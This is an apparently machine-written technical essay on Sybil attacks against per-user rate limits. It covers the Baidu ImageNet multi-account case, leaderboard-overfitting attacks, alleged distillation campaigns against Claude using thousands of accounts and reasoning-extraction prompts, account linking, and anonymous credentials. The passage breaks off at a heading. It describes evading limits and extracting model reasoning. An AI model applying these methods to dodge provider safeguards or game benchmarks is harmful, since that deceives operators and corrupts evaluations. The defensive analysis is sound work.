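# Sybil and multi-identity probing: why per-user rate limits fail against coordinated accounts and how shared accounting can respond

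## What a per-user limit counts and why extra identities defeat it

A per-user limit caps what one user of a service may request in a given time, such as web requests per minute, questions to a language model per day, or competition entries per week. Some operators set these limits to keep their machines from overloading, and others to restrict how much anyone can learn from a data set or copy from a model. In practice, the service counts accounts, keys or addresses because it cannot directly identify the people behind them, so a person with ten accounts gets ten allowances. Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one party uses many identities that each pose as a separate user.

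### The ImageNet test server

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge was a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories. The organisers kept the correct labels for the test photographs secret, and teams uploaded their programs' answers to a server that returned a score. The upload page read, "you cannot make more than 2 submissions per week". On 19 May 2015, ImageNet (2015) announced that one group had got round this rule by using multiple accounts. In a second notice, dated 2 June, ImageNet named a team from the Chinese search company Baidu and reported at least 30 accounts and at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 submissions in five days of March. The organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked it to stay away from the server and the challenge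 for 12 months.

The period was about 24 weeks, so one account that kept to the rule could have made 48 submissions, and five accounts were enough for 200. The burst in March needed 21 accounts, if all of it fell within one week as the server counts weeks. Thirty accounts could together make 60 submissions a week, so every one of them could have kept to the rule throughout.

Ren Wu, who led the team, denied cheating. He argued, as reported in AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015), that the rule limited each individual, since a limit on teams would have read "your team". The team's paper had five authors, so he calculated that they could upload about 260 times (ten a week for half a year), and they had uploaded about 200 times. He conceded that the team had twice gone over ten in a week. Baidu's own inquiry concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers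 to submit more than twice a week, and the company dismissed him. Wu's reading was self-serving, but the wording allowed it. The rule addressed "you" and the server counted accounts, while the organisers were worried about the total that one team could collect.

Bruintjes, Lengyel and colleagues ran a series of computer-vision contests from 2020 to 2023 with a similar cap on test-set evaluations. In *Data-Efficient Challenges in Visual Inductive Priors* (2025), they report some evidence that competitors evaded the cap by registering several accounts. They could not prove it, so they took no action.

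### What repeated scores give away

Each released score reveals a little information about the hidden labels, and that information adds up. The organisers' second notice described two ways to exploit this. A team can submit many slight variants of one program and keep whichever happens to score best, or it can choose its next line of research based on what worked on the test data.

A rough calculation shows the scale of the first effect. AIwire gives Baidu's reported error rate as 4.58% and Google's earlier one as 4.8%, on a test of 100,000 images, so Baidu led by 0.22 percentage points, or about 220 images. At that error rate, luck in the choice of test images moves a score by about 0.07 points either way, and the best of 200 equally good and unrelated entries would look about 0.18 points better than it was. Baidu's entries resembled one another, so selection alone probably gave the team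 less than that. The same effect can occur without extra accounts. Before launching its Llama 4 models, Meta privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes. A simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the gain from testing 20 variants and keeping the best at about 50 rating points.

A contestant can distort the leaderboard much more by using old scores to build new entries. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, analysed the simplest case, in which the hidden labels are n zeros and ones. A random guess at all the labels usually scores above or below half by roughly 1/√n. A majority vote over many guesses that scored above half agrees with the hidden labels considerably more often than a typical one of those guesses does. After k scores, the vote's advantage over chance is of the order of √(k/n), even though it reflects no skill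 at the task. In their simulation, the leaderboard scored 4,000 labels, and the final entry did no better than coin-tossing on another 8,000 labels that were not used for scoring. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, ran this attack on 1,000 labels and saw the displayed score climb from 50% to 80% within 1,000 submissions.

Blum and Hardt also proposed a remedy, the Ladder. The server publishes a new score only when it beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This hides small lucky fluctuations, and the worst-case error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Blum and Hardt point out that if the server keeps one Ladder for each team, the guarantee assumes that nobody has several accounts. Zheng calculated that, ignoring logarithms, on the order of M/ε³ test examples are enough to keep the error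 within ε, where M is the number of accounts. For an error of 0.01, that means about a million examples against one account and 30 million against thirty. This is an upper bound, so the true requirement could be lower. Zheng also describes an extreme case that does not depend on the bound, in which a contestant opens a new account for every submission. That contestant never has a previous best to beat, so the Ladder works exactly like an ordinary leaderboard. Blum and Hardt's more conservative design keeps one Ladder for each rank on the board, regardless of who made each submission.

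Ordinary contestants seem to do little of this damage. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, cite a study of more than a hundred Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting (tuning to the quirks of one test set) from normal use. But they also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using feedback that revealed task-by-task results for any entry that no earlier entry had matched or beaten on every task. On average, the attacker finished first on the reused test questions, but not on fresh ones, in 95% of trials. The figure was 49% when the feedback showed only new overall records. These attacks took 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on each of the others. At ImageNet's limit of two submissions a week, one account would need almost 20 years to make 2,048 submissions, while thirty accounts would need about 34 weeks.

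### Identities, actors and agents

Wu and the organisers disagreed about who "you" meant, so the terms need defining. An **identity** is whatever a service counts as one user: an account, an API key (a secret string that a program sends with each request), a network address, or an AI agent's credential. An **actor** is the person or organisation behind one or more identities. **Sybil identities** are several identities that one actor controls and presents as independent. By these definitions, the Baidu team was one actor with at least 30 identities.

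*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines two more terms. A **linkable group** is a set of requests that the service can tell belong together, from signals such as account details, timing and routing. An **access coalition** is a party that receives a set of answers and can combine them, whether or not the service can detect this. The two need not match. A university that sends all its traffic through one network address may look like a single linkable group, even though it contains thousands of students who don't share their answers. Thirty accounts with nothing visible in common are thirty linkable groups, but a team that reads all their answers is one access coalition. The team combines the answers outside the service, so the request log has no record of it.

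The **accounting unit** is what a service counts use against. This is a single identity under a per-identity limit and something wider under shared accounting, such as a group of linked accounts or the data itself.

AI agents make it common for one actor to have many identities. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task on its own, often by calling other services. One operator can run hundreds of agents at once, each with its own session or credential. Even though the operator may only want speed, a per-identity limit grants every agent a full allowance, and the operator receives all the answers. The agents become Sybil identities when the operator passes them off as independent.

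It is hard to say how common this is on ordinary services, but there is some evidence from a public registry built on ERC-8004, a standard for registering and rating AI agents on blockchains. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) flagged as Sybil 96.3% of the feedback records on one chain, BSC, and about 41% of those on Ethereum. On a third chain, Base, the flagged share was 92.6% both for records that declared a proof of payment and for records with no evidence of interaction at all. These are a detector's flags rather than confirmed cases, and they concern ratings, where a fake identity can benefit its owner immediately. They still suggest what happens when new identities are easy to create and nobody checks the evidence they provide.

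### Douceur's argument

An obvious remedy is to allow each actor only one identity. Douceur worked out when a system can enforce this in *The Sybil Attack*, the 2002 paper that named the problem. He studied peer-to-peer networks, in which computers store files or do work for one another without a central server. These networks protect themselves by keeping copies on several independent machines. If one machine poses as several, all the copies may be on that machine.

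His assumptions favour the defender. Every participant can broadcast to all the others, every message arrives within a bounded time, and nobody can cut anyone off. Participants have enough computing power to use public-key cryptography but not enough to break it, so each can use the fingerprint of a public key as an identity that no one else can forge. The model has no trusted authority to certify who is who. Cryptography cannot replace one, because a participant can use a key to prove that it is the same party as yesterday, but nobody can tell from two keys alone whether they belong to different parties.

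Without an authority, a participant can test newcomers directly or take the word of others. A direct test must demand something that one machine could not do while posing as two, which means that it must use up a limited resource. Douceur considers three:

- **Communication.** The tester asks everyone to reply and accepts only the replies that arrive within a short interval.
- **Storage.** The tester sends each identity a large amount of unique data that nobody can compress, then asks for random excerpts to check that the identity still holds it.
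- **Computation.** The tester sets each identity its own puzzle, which takes many attempts to solve and a single step to check.

All of them have the same two weaknesses. First, a test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass it ρ times. If the weakest honest user has an old telephone and the attacker has a thousand times its computing power, the attacker can pass the puzzle under a thousand false identities. Second, unless the tester examines all identities at the same moment, the attacker can pass with one, free the resource and reuse it for the next, indefinitely. Storage is a partial exception, because the tester can keep asking for excerpts of the stored data for as long as the identity exists, but honest participants must then give up most of their disks to the test.

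Vouching works no better. Suppose a participant accepts any newcomer for whom q accepted identities vouch. Once an attacker has q accepted identities, they can vouch for any number of others. If the honest participants run their tests at different times, even an attacker with minimal resources can present a different identity to each group of q testers. With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, that yields 100 identities.

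A system would therefore rule out Sybil identities if all participants had nearly equal resources, everyone tested every identity at the same time, and each identity needed more vouchers than there were faulty participants. Douceur concludes that no large system can assume these conditions or bring them about.

A company with a sign-up page is in a better position than a peer-to-peer network because it can act as the authority that the model leaves out. Much of the later literature relied on such an authority. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* sorted 90 papers, and about half of them either proposed certification or stated the problem without solving it. But the protection an authority provides depends on what it knows about the applicant. A service that opens an account for anyone with an e-mail address relies on e-mail providers to tell applicants apart. Douceur warned that a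 system that identifies machines by network address similarly depends on whoever allocates the addresses, and a change in the addressing scheme can undo the protection even if the system itself stays the same. The timing obstacle also remains for a central service. Sign-ups arrive one after another, so an actor who can pass the sign-up test once can usually pass it again, although each new identity takes more effort or money.

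### What it costs to stay under the limit

The price matters because the rest is simple arithmetic. Suppose that an actor wants N answers within T days and that the service allows each identity L requests a day. One identity can collect L·T answers in that time, so the actor needs

K = N / (L·T), rounded up,

and if each new identity costs p, the added cost is K·p. Take N = 100,000 and L = 100. One account needs 1,000 days, and 1,000 accounts need one day. The prices in the table are illustrative, chosen to show the range, and are not market quotations.

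| Time allowed | Identities needed | Cost at $0.10 each | Cost at $1 each | Cost at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 days | 1 | $0.10 | $1 | $20 |
| 100 days | 10 | $1 | $10 | $200 |
| 30 days | 34 | $3.40 | $34 | $680 |
| 1 day | 1,000 | $100 | $1,000 | $20,000 |

In every row, the actor ends up with the same 100,000 answers. The limit fixes the number of account-days the job takes (here 1,000), and the actor chooses whether to use more accounts or wait more days. Without a lifetime limit, even a single honest-looking account can collect all the answers, and the daily limit determines only how long that takes.

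Lowering the limit is a poor defense. If the service cuts L from 100 to 10, the actor needs ten times as many identities, but at ten cents each the one-day job still costs only $1,000. Meanwhile, every honest user loses 90% of their allowance. Raising p hurts the actor more, because the actor pays it a thousand times and an honest user pays it once. Closing accounts early also helps, because an account's lifetime replaces T in the formula when it is shorter than T. If the service closes each of the actor's accounts after two days, the job takes at least 500 accounts, however long the actor is willing to wait.

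### What the limit protects, and what to count

Whether any of this matters depends on what the limit is for. A count that resets every night is suited to protecting capacity, because requests answered yesterday don't use today's machines. It is poorly suited to restricting information, because an access coalition keeps the answers it received on earlier days.

| What the limit protects | What each request uses up | Suitable accounting unit |
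|---|---|---|
| Service capacity | Machine time, which renews itself | The account, with a ceiling for the whole service |
| Facts about a data set | The secrecy of records or test labels | The record or data set, counted over everyone who queries it |
| A dangerous capability | Part of the distance to a complete harmful result | The linked group, and the topic where linking fails |
| The model itself | Part of the work of building a copy | The linked group, together with traffic across the whole service |

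The risk to a data set from repeated queries depends very little on who sends them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), organisers had by 2024 reported about 10,000 scores on one private set of 100 tasks from ARC, a series of reasoning puzzles for AI systems, and they acknowledged the risk of overfitting. The risk would have been the same if each entrant had used only one account, because entrants read one another's results and build on them. It therefore makes sense to count scores for the test set as a whole rather than for each user. A privacy budget follows the same logic by capping what all released answers together may reveal about one record.

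With a dangerous capability, the recipient matters again. An actor can split a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable alone, and the harm arises when all the pieces reach the same access coalition. The same pieces spread among thirty unrelated people may be harmless. Counting requests by linked group therefore tracks the harm most closely. Counting by topic is a substitute when the service cannot link the accounts, but it also counts students and professionals with ordinary reasons to ask. It helps less against model copying, the training of one model on another's collected answers without permission. A copier may want answers about everything, and the campaigns reported by language model developers spread their requests over many accounts.

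A service can keep several of these counts at once. For example, a query to a medical database can count against both the account's daily allowance and the permanent budget of the records it touches, and the service refuses the query if either has run out.

Per-user limits are still useful in such an arrangement, because most overuse involves no Sybil identities. A script stuck in a loop, or a customer with an unusually large job, sends everything through one account, and a cap on that account leaves capacity for other users. Extra identities can also defeat fair sharing, but the actor needs enough of them to match everyone else's use. If a busy service divides its capacity equally among accounts and has 999 other active users, an actor who wants half of the total must keep 999 accounts running. The operator sees the load on the same day and can add machines or lower the cap, and the capacity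 is free again once the accounts stop.

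## Linking accounts to one actor and making new identities costly

Companies that sell access to language models have begun to publish figures on model copying, which the industry calls "distillation," by actors with thousands of accounts. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, the developer of Claude. They are enough to estimate roughly how much each account did, and therefore what a per-account limit could have caught.

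### The load on each account

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of conducting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and its answer. The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, but the number varied widely. Anthropic attributes over 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot and says they ran through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than a thousand, those accounts averaged more than 3,400 exchanges each.

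Two later disclosures also give dates. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* describes a letter of 10 June in which Anthropic told two US senators about a campaign by operators affiliated with the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on 10 September, describes more campaigns. The daily loads below assume that every account was active for the whole period.

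| Alleged campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, extraction of Claude's reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |

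The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. The figure of 3,500 accounts is for the busiest day only, so dividing the exchanges by it would not give a meaningful average per account. Anthropic says the operators had two main pools of accounts, the first with nearly 5,000, but gives no total number of accounts for the three months.

The last row covers requests that real people made to Moonshot's Kimi model for ordinary purposes. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded the requests to Claude, showed customers Claude's answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training.

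Other sources confirm the pattern but don't give the load per account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports a campaign of over 100,000 prompts that tried to make the Gemini model write out its full reasoning, but not how many accounts sent them. On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of copying American models. The advisory describes query volumes from thousands to millions on a single topic, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026).

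All these attributions are the accusers' claims, and outsiders cannot check them against the account records. Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Alibaba had not replied to the Chinese newspaper Global Times about the June letter when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. China's commerce ministry called the advisory groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*).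 Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with the companies it accuses and campaigns for tighter export controls on chips. The reported loads are still useful for designing limits, whichever company was behind them.

A per-account cap of 500 exchanges a day would have cut volume on Alibaba's busiest day by about 40%. The operators could have restored it with 6,000 accounts, and by Anthropic's figures they already had nearly 5,000 in one pool. The cap would also block some paying customers, because a programmer's coding agent can easily send hundreds of requests in a working day.

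A per-account cap cannot separate the accounts at the bottom of the table from ordinary users. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, simulated copying a model with 50 accounts that each sent as many queries as a typical user in a large public log of chatbot conversations. Together they sent about 1,640 queries a week, or just under five a day each. The log covers consumer chat in 2023 and 2024, and Khilar left out anyone with fewer than ten queries in a week, but it shows that six a day is ordinary. Even if each account in the alleged Moonshot relay had lasted only two of the ten days, it would have sent 28 requests a day, which is one long conversation.

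Per-account monitoring can use more than the number of requests. SecureWorld reports that the advisory recommends comparing what an account pays with how much it uses, and flagging new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage. These checks are suited to detecting an operator who buys subscriptions in bulk and runs each at full capacity, but an account that makes six requests a day passes them as well as a check on request count.

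### Evidence that accounts belong together

A service must link coordinated accounts before it can count their usage together. Metadata linkage does this using records associated with requests, such as who paid and where the connection came from. To apply a shared limit, the provider only needs to know that one actor controls the accounts. Identifying that actor takes more evidence and is needed mainly for legal action or a public accusation.

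Shared payment details are among the stronger signs that accounts belong to one actor, since strangers rarely pay with the same card. Anthropic says that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek shared payment methods and had identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. It interpreted this as load balancing, which means spreading work evenly over many accounts to get more through and attract less attention. Payment details are weaker evidence when an operator uses many card numbers, as the operators of the first Alibaba pool allegedly did with virtual cards. A shared card can also link people who are acting separately. A university department may pay for fifty researchers with one card, and a service that treats them as one actor will make them share a single allowance.

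Network addresses are easier to collect but much less reliable. Anthropic lists correlation between addresses as evidence for its February attributions. But one address can serve a whole campus, and the advisory, according to The Next Web, describes single accounts used from many addresses. Proxy services, which pass on other people's traffic, cause both problems. In February Anthropic described a proxy network with more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed copying with unrelated customers' requests. In September it added that some accounts in the alleged Alibaba campaign also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. A service that grouped this traffic by proxy would put at least three access coalitions in one linkable group, even though they are rivals and presumably do not share their answers.

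Timing can show that accounts are acting together, and sometimes why. Anthropic says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours, and that the campaign's timing fitted MiniMax's public product plans. The match with the product plans helped identify the company. The rapid switch is weaker evidence than it looks, because many ordinary customers also try a new model on the day it appears. A better measure is how closely the timing of a set of accounts matches, compared with that of other accounts that day.

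A shared template is a block of identical text in requests from different accounts. The accounts linked to Alibaba allegedly added one fixed instruction to each request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that this common text allowed Anthropic to treat the activity as a single coordinated effort. The danger here is popular software. Many programs insert the same hidden instructions into every user's requests, so a template from a widely used coding tool would link everyone who has installed it. A template is good evidence only if it is rare among other customers. (Detection from what the requests are about, when no such text or metadata is available, is a separate problem for a later section.)

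Request metadata, the technical information that travels with a request, was the main evidence connecting accounts with named companies. Anthropic says this metadata led to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, but does not say which fields it used. Such evidence is available only when the people running the accounts carelessly leave identifying details in their requests. SecureWorld reports that the advisory describes systems that remove identifying metadata automatically. Third-party aggregators, which resell access to many models through one connection, may also remove it, and all of an aggregator's customers can then look like the same user.

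### Why weak links merge strangers

Chance matches can outnumber true links on a large service because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of accounts. If one actor holds thirty of a service's million accounts, those thirty make 435 of its roughly 500 billion pairs. A sign that appears in every true pair and, by coincidence, in one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links along with the 435 true ones. Even if the coincidence occurred in only one unrelated pair in a billion, about half the links would be false.

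Combining signs that two accounts belong to one actor helps if the signs are independent. If two signs each match by chance in one pair in 100,000, both match in one pair in ten billion, which leaves about 50 false links among a million accounts. But students in one class share an address, a deadline and perhaps a teacher's template because they are in the same class. Multiplying the three probabilities as if they were independent would make the students' accounts look almost certainly like Sybil identities.

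Grouping can then enlarge the error. The simplest method joins accounts A and C whenever A matches B and B matches C, so a single account that uses both a campus network and a commercial proxy can join the whole campus to the proxy's customers. A service can limit this by giving a sign less weight the more accounts share it. A card number shared by three accounts might be enough to join them, while an IP address shared by 5,000 should never join accounts without other evidence.

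Resellers need different treatment because a single reseller account combines several actors. In the biological misuse section of its September report, Anthropic describes one account that passed on requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages within days. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A limit on the account would have counted everyone else's use against that customer, and a ban would have removed them all. A provider can require legitimate resellers to tag each end customer's requests with a stable code, then count usage by code. Since a dishonest reseller could invent codes, the provider also needs to cap the reseller's total usage.

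The evidence a service needs to link accounts depends on what it does with the link. If two accounts only share an allowance, a mistaken link takes some capacity from their owners, but a mistaken ban may make them lose their work. The service can therefore apply shared limits on moderate evidence and require more before it closes any account.

The service can also use accounts it has already linked to find others by their queries, without relying on metadata for every account. In Khilar's experiments, a program given 30% of the coordinated accounts found 96–100% of them by looking for others whose queries varied in the same way. However, the program was also given the size of the campaign in advance and used thresholds that a real service could not have set. A few solid links from payment records may therefore be more useful than thousands of doubtful ones from addresses.

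No single provider sees all the requests, because the accused companies spread them over accounts, models and platforms, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. Music Business Worldwide, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have agreed to share information about distillation attempts. Anthropic argues that antitrust rules make this harder than it should be. SecureWorld points out that the advisory calls for wider sharing but does not say who would organise it or what legal protection participants would have. Pooled records also carry privacy risks, which a later section covers.

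Banning correctly linked accounts helps only temporarily if the actor can easily replace them. When Anthropic banned the first pool of accounts it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

### Raising the price of an identity

Extra identities cost an actor K·p, where K is the number needed and p is what the actor actually pays for each. Anthropic says that proxy services open accounts with stolen cards and false identities and use stolen API keys, so a sign-up fee may fall on the card's owner. Useful measures burden the actor even when the money and the name belong to others.

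Identity verification requires proof such as a telephone number, an official document or confirmation from an employer. Checking everyone is expensive and deters honest users. Anthropic instead requires verification when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or of use from a country it does not serve, and bans accounts that fail. In February it had tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts used most. Verifying users on suspicion makes false alarms less harmful, because a wrongly suspected user can show a document and carry on, but users without an acceptable document still lose access.

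A service can require a deposit D for each account and refund it after a period without abuse. If the service confiscates a share q of an actor's deposits and wrongly confiscates a share f of honest ones, an actor with K accounts expects to lose K·q·D and an honest user with one account expects to lose f·D. For D = $20, q = 0.5 and f = 0.001, an actor with 1,000 accounts must put up $20,000 at the start and expects to lose $10,000, while an honest user expects to lose two cents. The deposit still excludes some honest users who don't have $20 to spare, and it doesn't deter an actor who pays with stolen cards, because they risk none of their own money.

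An actor can age accounts just by waiting. Someone who registers 1,000 accounts today and leaves them idle will have 1,000 month-old accounts next month. Account age is a better sign when the service counts only months of normal, paid use.

Limits that grow with trust put age to better use, since a new account gets a small allowance and earns a larger one. The cost formula needs one change to cover them. If the allowance on an account's d-th day is L_d, an account that survives T days collects

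S(T) = L₁ + L₂ + … + L_T

answers, and the actor needs K = N / S(T) identities, rounded up. As before, let the actor want N = 100,000 answers and the full allowance be 100 a day. The growing limit starts at 5 a day and rises by 5 each day until it reaches 100 on day 20.

| Days each account lasts | Identities needed, fixed limit | Identities needed, growing limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
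| 2 | 500 | 6,667 |
| 10 | 100 | 364 |
| 30 | 34 | 49 |
| 100 | 10 | 12 |

The growing limit is effective only if the service detects the actor's accounts quickly. If the service closes them after two days, the job takes about thirteen times as many identities as it would under a fixed limit. If they stay open for 100 days, the actor needs just two more. Idle time must not count toward raising the limit, or the actor will wait 20 days and then collect all 100,000 answers in one day from 1,000 accounts. The growing limit also restricts honest newcomers, who get 1,050 answers in their first 20 days instead of the 2,000 they would get under the fixed limit. A service can let them skip the wait by verifying their identity.

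Growing limits don't constrain accounts that each request few answers. Over ten days the schedule allows each account 275 answers, and the accounts in the alleged Moonshot relay used about 56 each. Only the price of an account matters at loads this low. 5,380 accounts cost $5,380 at $1 each and $107,600 at $20 each.

A service can also withhold some functions from new accounts. With its Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing the part of a conversation before the model's reasoning, because such edits are a common way to make the model reveal that reasoning. Most new customers will hardly notice this restriction, whereas a lower daily allowance affects all who use the service heavily.

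### Credentials that cap use without naming the user

Document checks leave a provider with a record of who asked what. Anonymous credentials can enforce a per-person cap without creating that record. An issuer checks people, a holder stores the credential on their device, and a service accepts it.

1. **Issue.** The holder shows the issuer whatever it requires, such as a passport or a paid account. The holder's device picks a secret number s and sends it in a disguised form, and the issuer signs it without learning s.
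2. **Present.** When the holder uses the service, the device proves that it has a valid signature on some secret number. It does so with a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the service of this fact and reveals nothing else. Each proof looks fresh, so the service cannot match two visits, and the issuer cannot match either of them with the person it checked.
3. **Cap.** The device also sends a tag, t = F(s, c, i), where c is a context such as "this service, 7 October" and i is a counter from 1 to L. The function F turns these inputs into a number that looks random, and the proof covers the tag, showing that the device calculated it correctly and that i is within the range. The service stores all the tags it has seen and refuses repeats.

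A holder has only L different tags for each context, so request L + 1 must repeat one. With L = 100, someone who opens thirty accounts and uses one credential for all of them still gets only 100 answers in total that day. The next day's context produces new tags that nobody can connect with the earlier ones.

Privacy Pass, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published as an internet standard in 2024, relies on single-use tokens and simpler mathematics. In one version, the device picks a random serial number, computes its hash h (a fixed-length fingerprint), and sends the issuer h·rᵉ, where r is a random number and e is part of the issuer's public key. The issuer raises this to its secret exponent d, which cancels e, and returns hᵈ·r. The device divides by r and keeps hᵈ, a valid signature that the issuer has never seen. All the arithmetic is modulo a large number. To make a request,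 the device sends the serial number and the signature, and the service checks that the token is genuine and unused.

The cap in Privacy Pass is the number of tokens the issuer gives each person, so the issuer must keep count, and the holder can save tokens or pass them on. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials, a later proposal from the same standards community, follows the three steps above, and each issued credential covers many requests. Checking these credentials requires the issuer's secret key, so the design suits a company that issues and accepts its own credentials better than an open system with many independent services.

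If requests are completely unlinkable, the service cannot tell which 100 requests came from one holder. It therefore cannot detect that together they form a split task, or ban the sender of one abusive request from sending the rest. A daily cap also resets each day, but the designer can prevent this by leaving the date out of c, which gives the holder a permanent total of L requests.

Another solution is to give each holder a permanent pseudonym at each service, P = F(s, name of the service). P stays the same at every visit, so the service can count or ban it, but it differs from one service to another. *Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) builds on this idea with a credential that shows its holder is a real person. The issuer gives each person at most one, and the holder's pseudonyms at different services must remain unlinkable even if the services and the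 issuer compare their records. Within a single service, a holder's requests can all be linked, and the pseudonym works much like an account that nobody can open twice.

### Who issues the credential, and who cannot get one

To ensure that each person has only one credential, the issuer must recognise an applicant who comes back under another name, because the cryptography does not check this. Douceur's model has no authority that can do so. A government can use its population register, but a bank or an employer knows only its own customers or staff. A phone maker can certify that a device is genuine, but this limits credentials per device, not per person, and an actor can buy more devices. Some projects compare iris scans, which requires no documents but does require people to trust a private organisation with their biometric data.

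If a service accepts five issuers that do not compare their lists, one person can hold five credentials and make 5·L requests instead of L. Accepting fewer issuers reduces this total but leaves more people without a qualifying credential. Hundreds of millions of people have no official proof of identity. Others live under a government whose credentials foreign services reject, cannot use the required telephone, or have good reason to avoid an official register. If many services require the same credential, someone whose credential is wrongly revoked loses access to all of them. It is therefore safer to use a credential to raise a person's limit than to require one for entry. People without one keep an allowance small enough that collecting many such allowances is slow.

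### Identifiers for agents

One operator may legitimately run many AI agents, so an agent identifier is useful for limits only if it leads back to whoever is responsible for the agent. In a delegation scheme, the operator obtains its own credential, then uses its key to sign a short certificate for each agent. The certificate contains the agent's key, what the agent may do and when its permission expires. The agent signs its requests, and the service follows the signatures back to the operator and counts each request against the operator's allowance. An operator with 300 agents gets one allowance to divide among them.

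Anonymous credentials can work in the same way. The holder of a credential with L = 100 could give counters 1 to 50 to one agent and 51 to 100 to another. If both agents tried to use counter 20 in the same context, they would produce the same tag, and the service would refuse the second request.

Delegation makes honest operators easy to count, but a dishonest operator can obtain several credentials and divide its agents among them. The scheme's strictness therefore depends on how well the issuer checks operators. The many suspect ratings in the ERC-8004 registry illustrate the risk of identifiers issued without such a check.

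### Rented and stolen identities

A valid credential shows that somebody passed the issuer's check, but that person may not be the one making the requests, because people can rent out their credentials and thieves can steal them. For an actor who rents credentials, p in the formula is the rent, which may be low because an owner who never uses the service gives up very little.

Several measures make it harder to use other people's credentials. Issuers can keep a credential's secret inside a chip that does not release it, so that the owner's device has to take part in every request. They can also make credentials expire, so that the owner must appear in person again. If the same credential also opens the owner's bank account or tax records, lending or losing it becomes riskier. None of these measures stops an owner who cooperates, but the cap per credential still helps because an owner cannot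 sell the same daily allowance at the same service twice. An actor who wants 5,380 allowances needs 5,380 credentials from people who agreed or were robbed, and recruiting them takes time and leaves traces.

Stolen business credentials are harder to price, since one key may carry a large company's whole allowance. They also make accounts harder to link to the attacker, because the payment details and organisation name are genuine and point to the victim. The service has to look for a change in behaviour instead, such as a company key that suddenly sends requests from new places at many times its normal volume. The best way to check whether the key was stolen is then to ask its legitimate owner.

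Some actors avoid the need for multiple identities by buying other people's conversations with a model. Anthropic says that the Chinese company SenseTime trained a model partly on conversations with Claude that it bought from data vendors, who got them from intermediaries that logged their users' exchanges. Even a perfectly enforced limit of one credential per person would not have blocked those conversations, because each user made no more than an ordinary number of requests and the answers came together only when the vendors sold them.

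## Keeping one privacy budget for the data instead of one for each user

A service that protects facts about people can keep a single count of what it has released about the data, regardless of who received it. This count still works when someone opens a thousand accounts, rents other people's credentials or buys their answers afterwards, because every answer came from the same data set. To keep the count, the service needs to measure how much each answer reveals, and differential privacy provides a way to do this.

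Exact statistics can expose a single person even when each statistic covers a large group. *LinkedIn's Audience Engagements API* (Rogers, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that shows marketers which articles groups of LinkedIn members read. In the paper's example of an attack, a marketer asks what chief executives in India read, then asks the same about people who are chief executives in India or at LinkedIn. Subtracting the first set of counts from the second reveals what LinkedIn's own chief executive reads. A minimum group size doesn't prevent this, since both groups are large, and a limit of one question per account doesn't prevent it if the marketer has two accounts.

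### What ε measures

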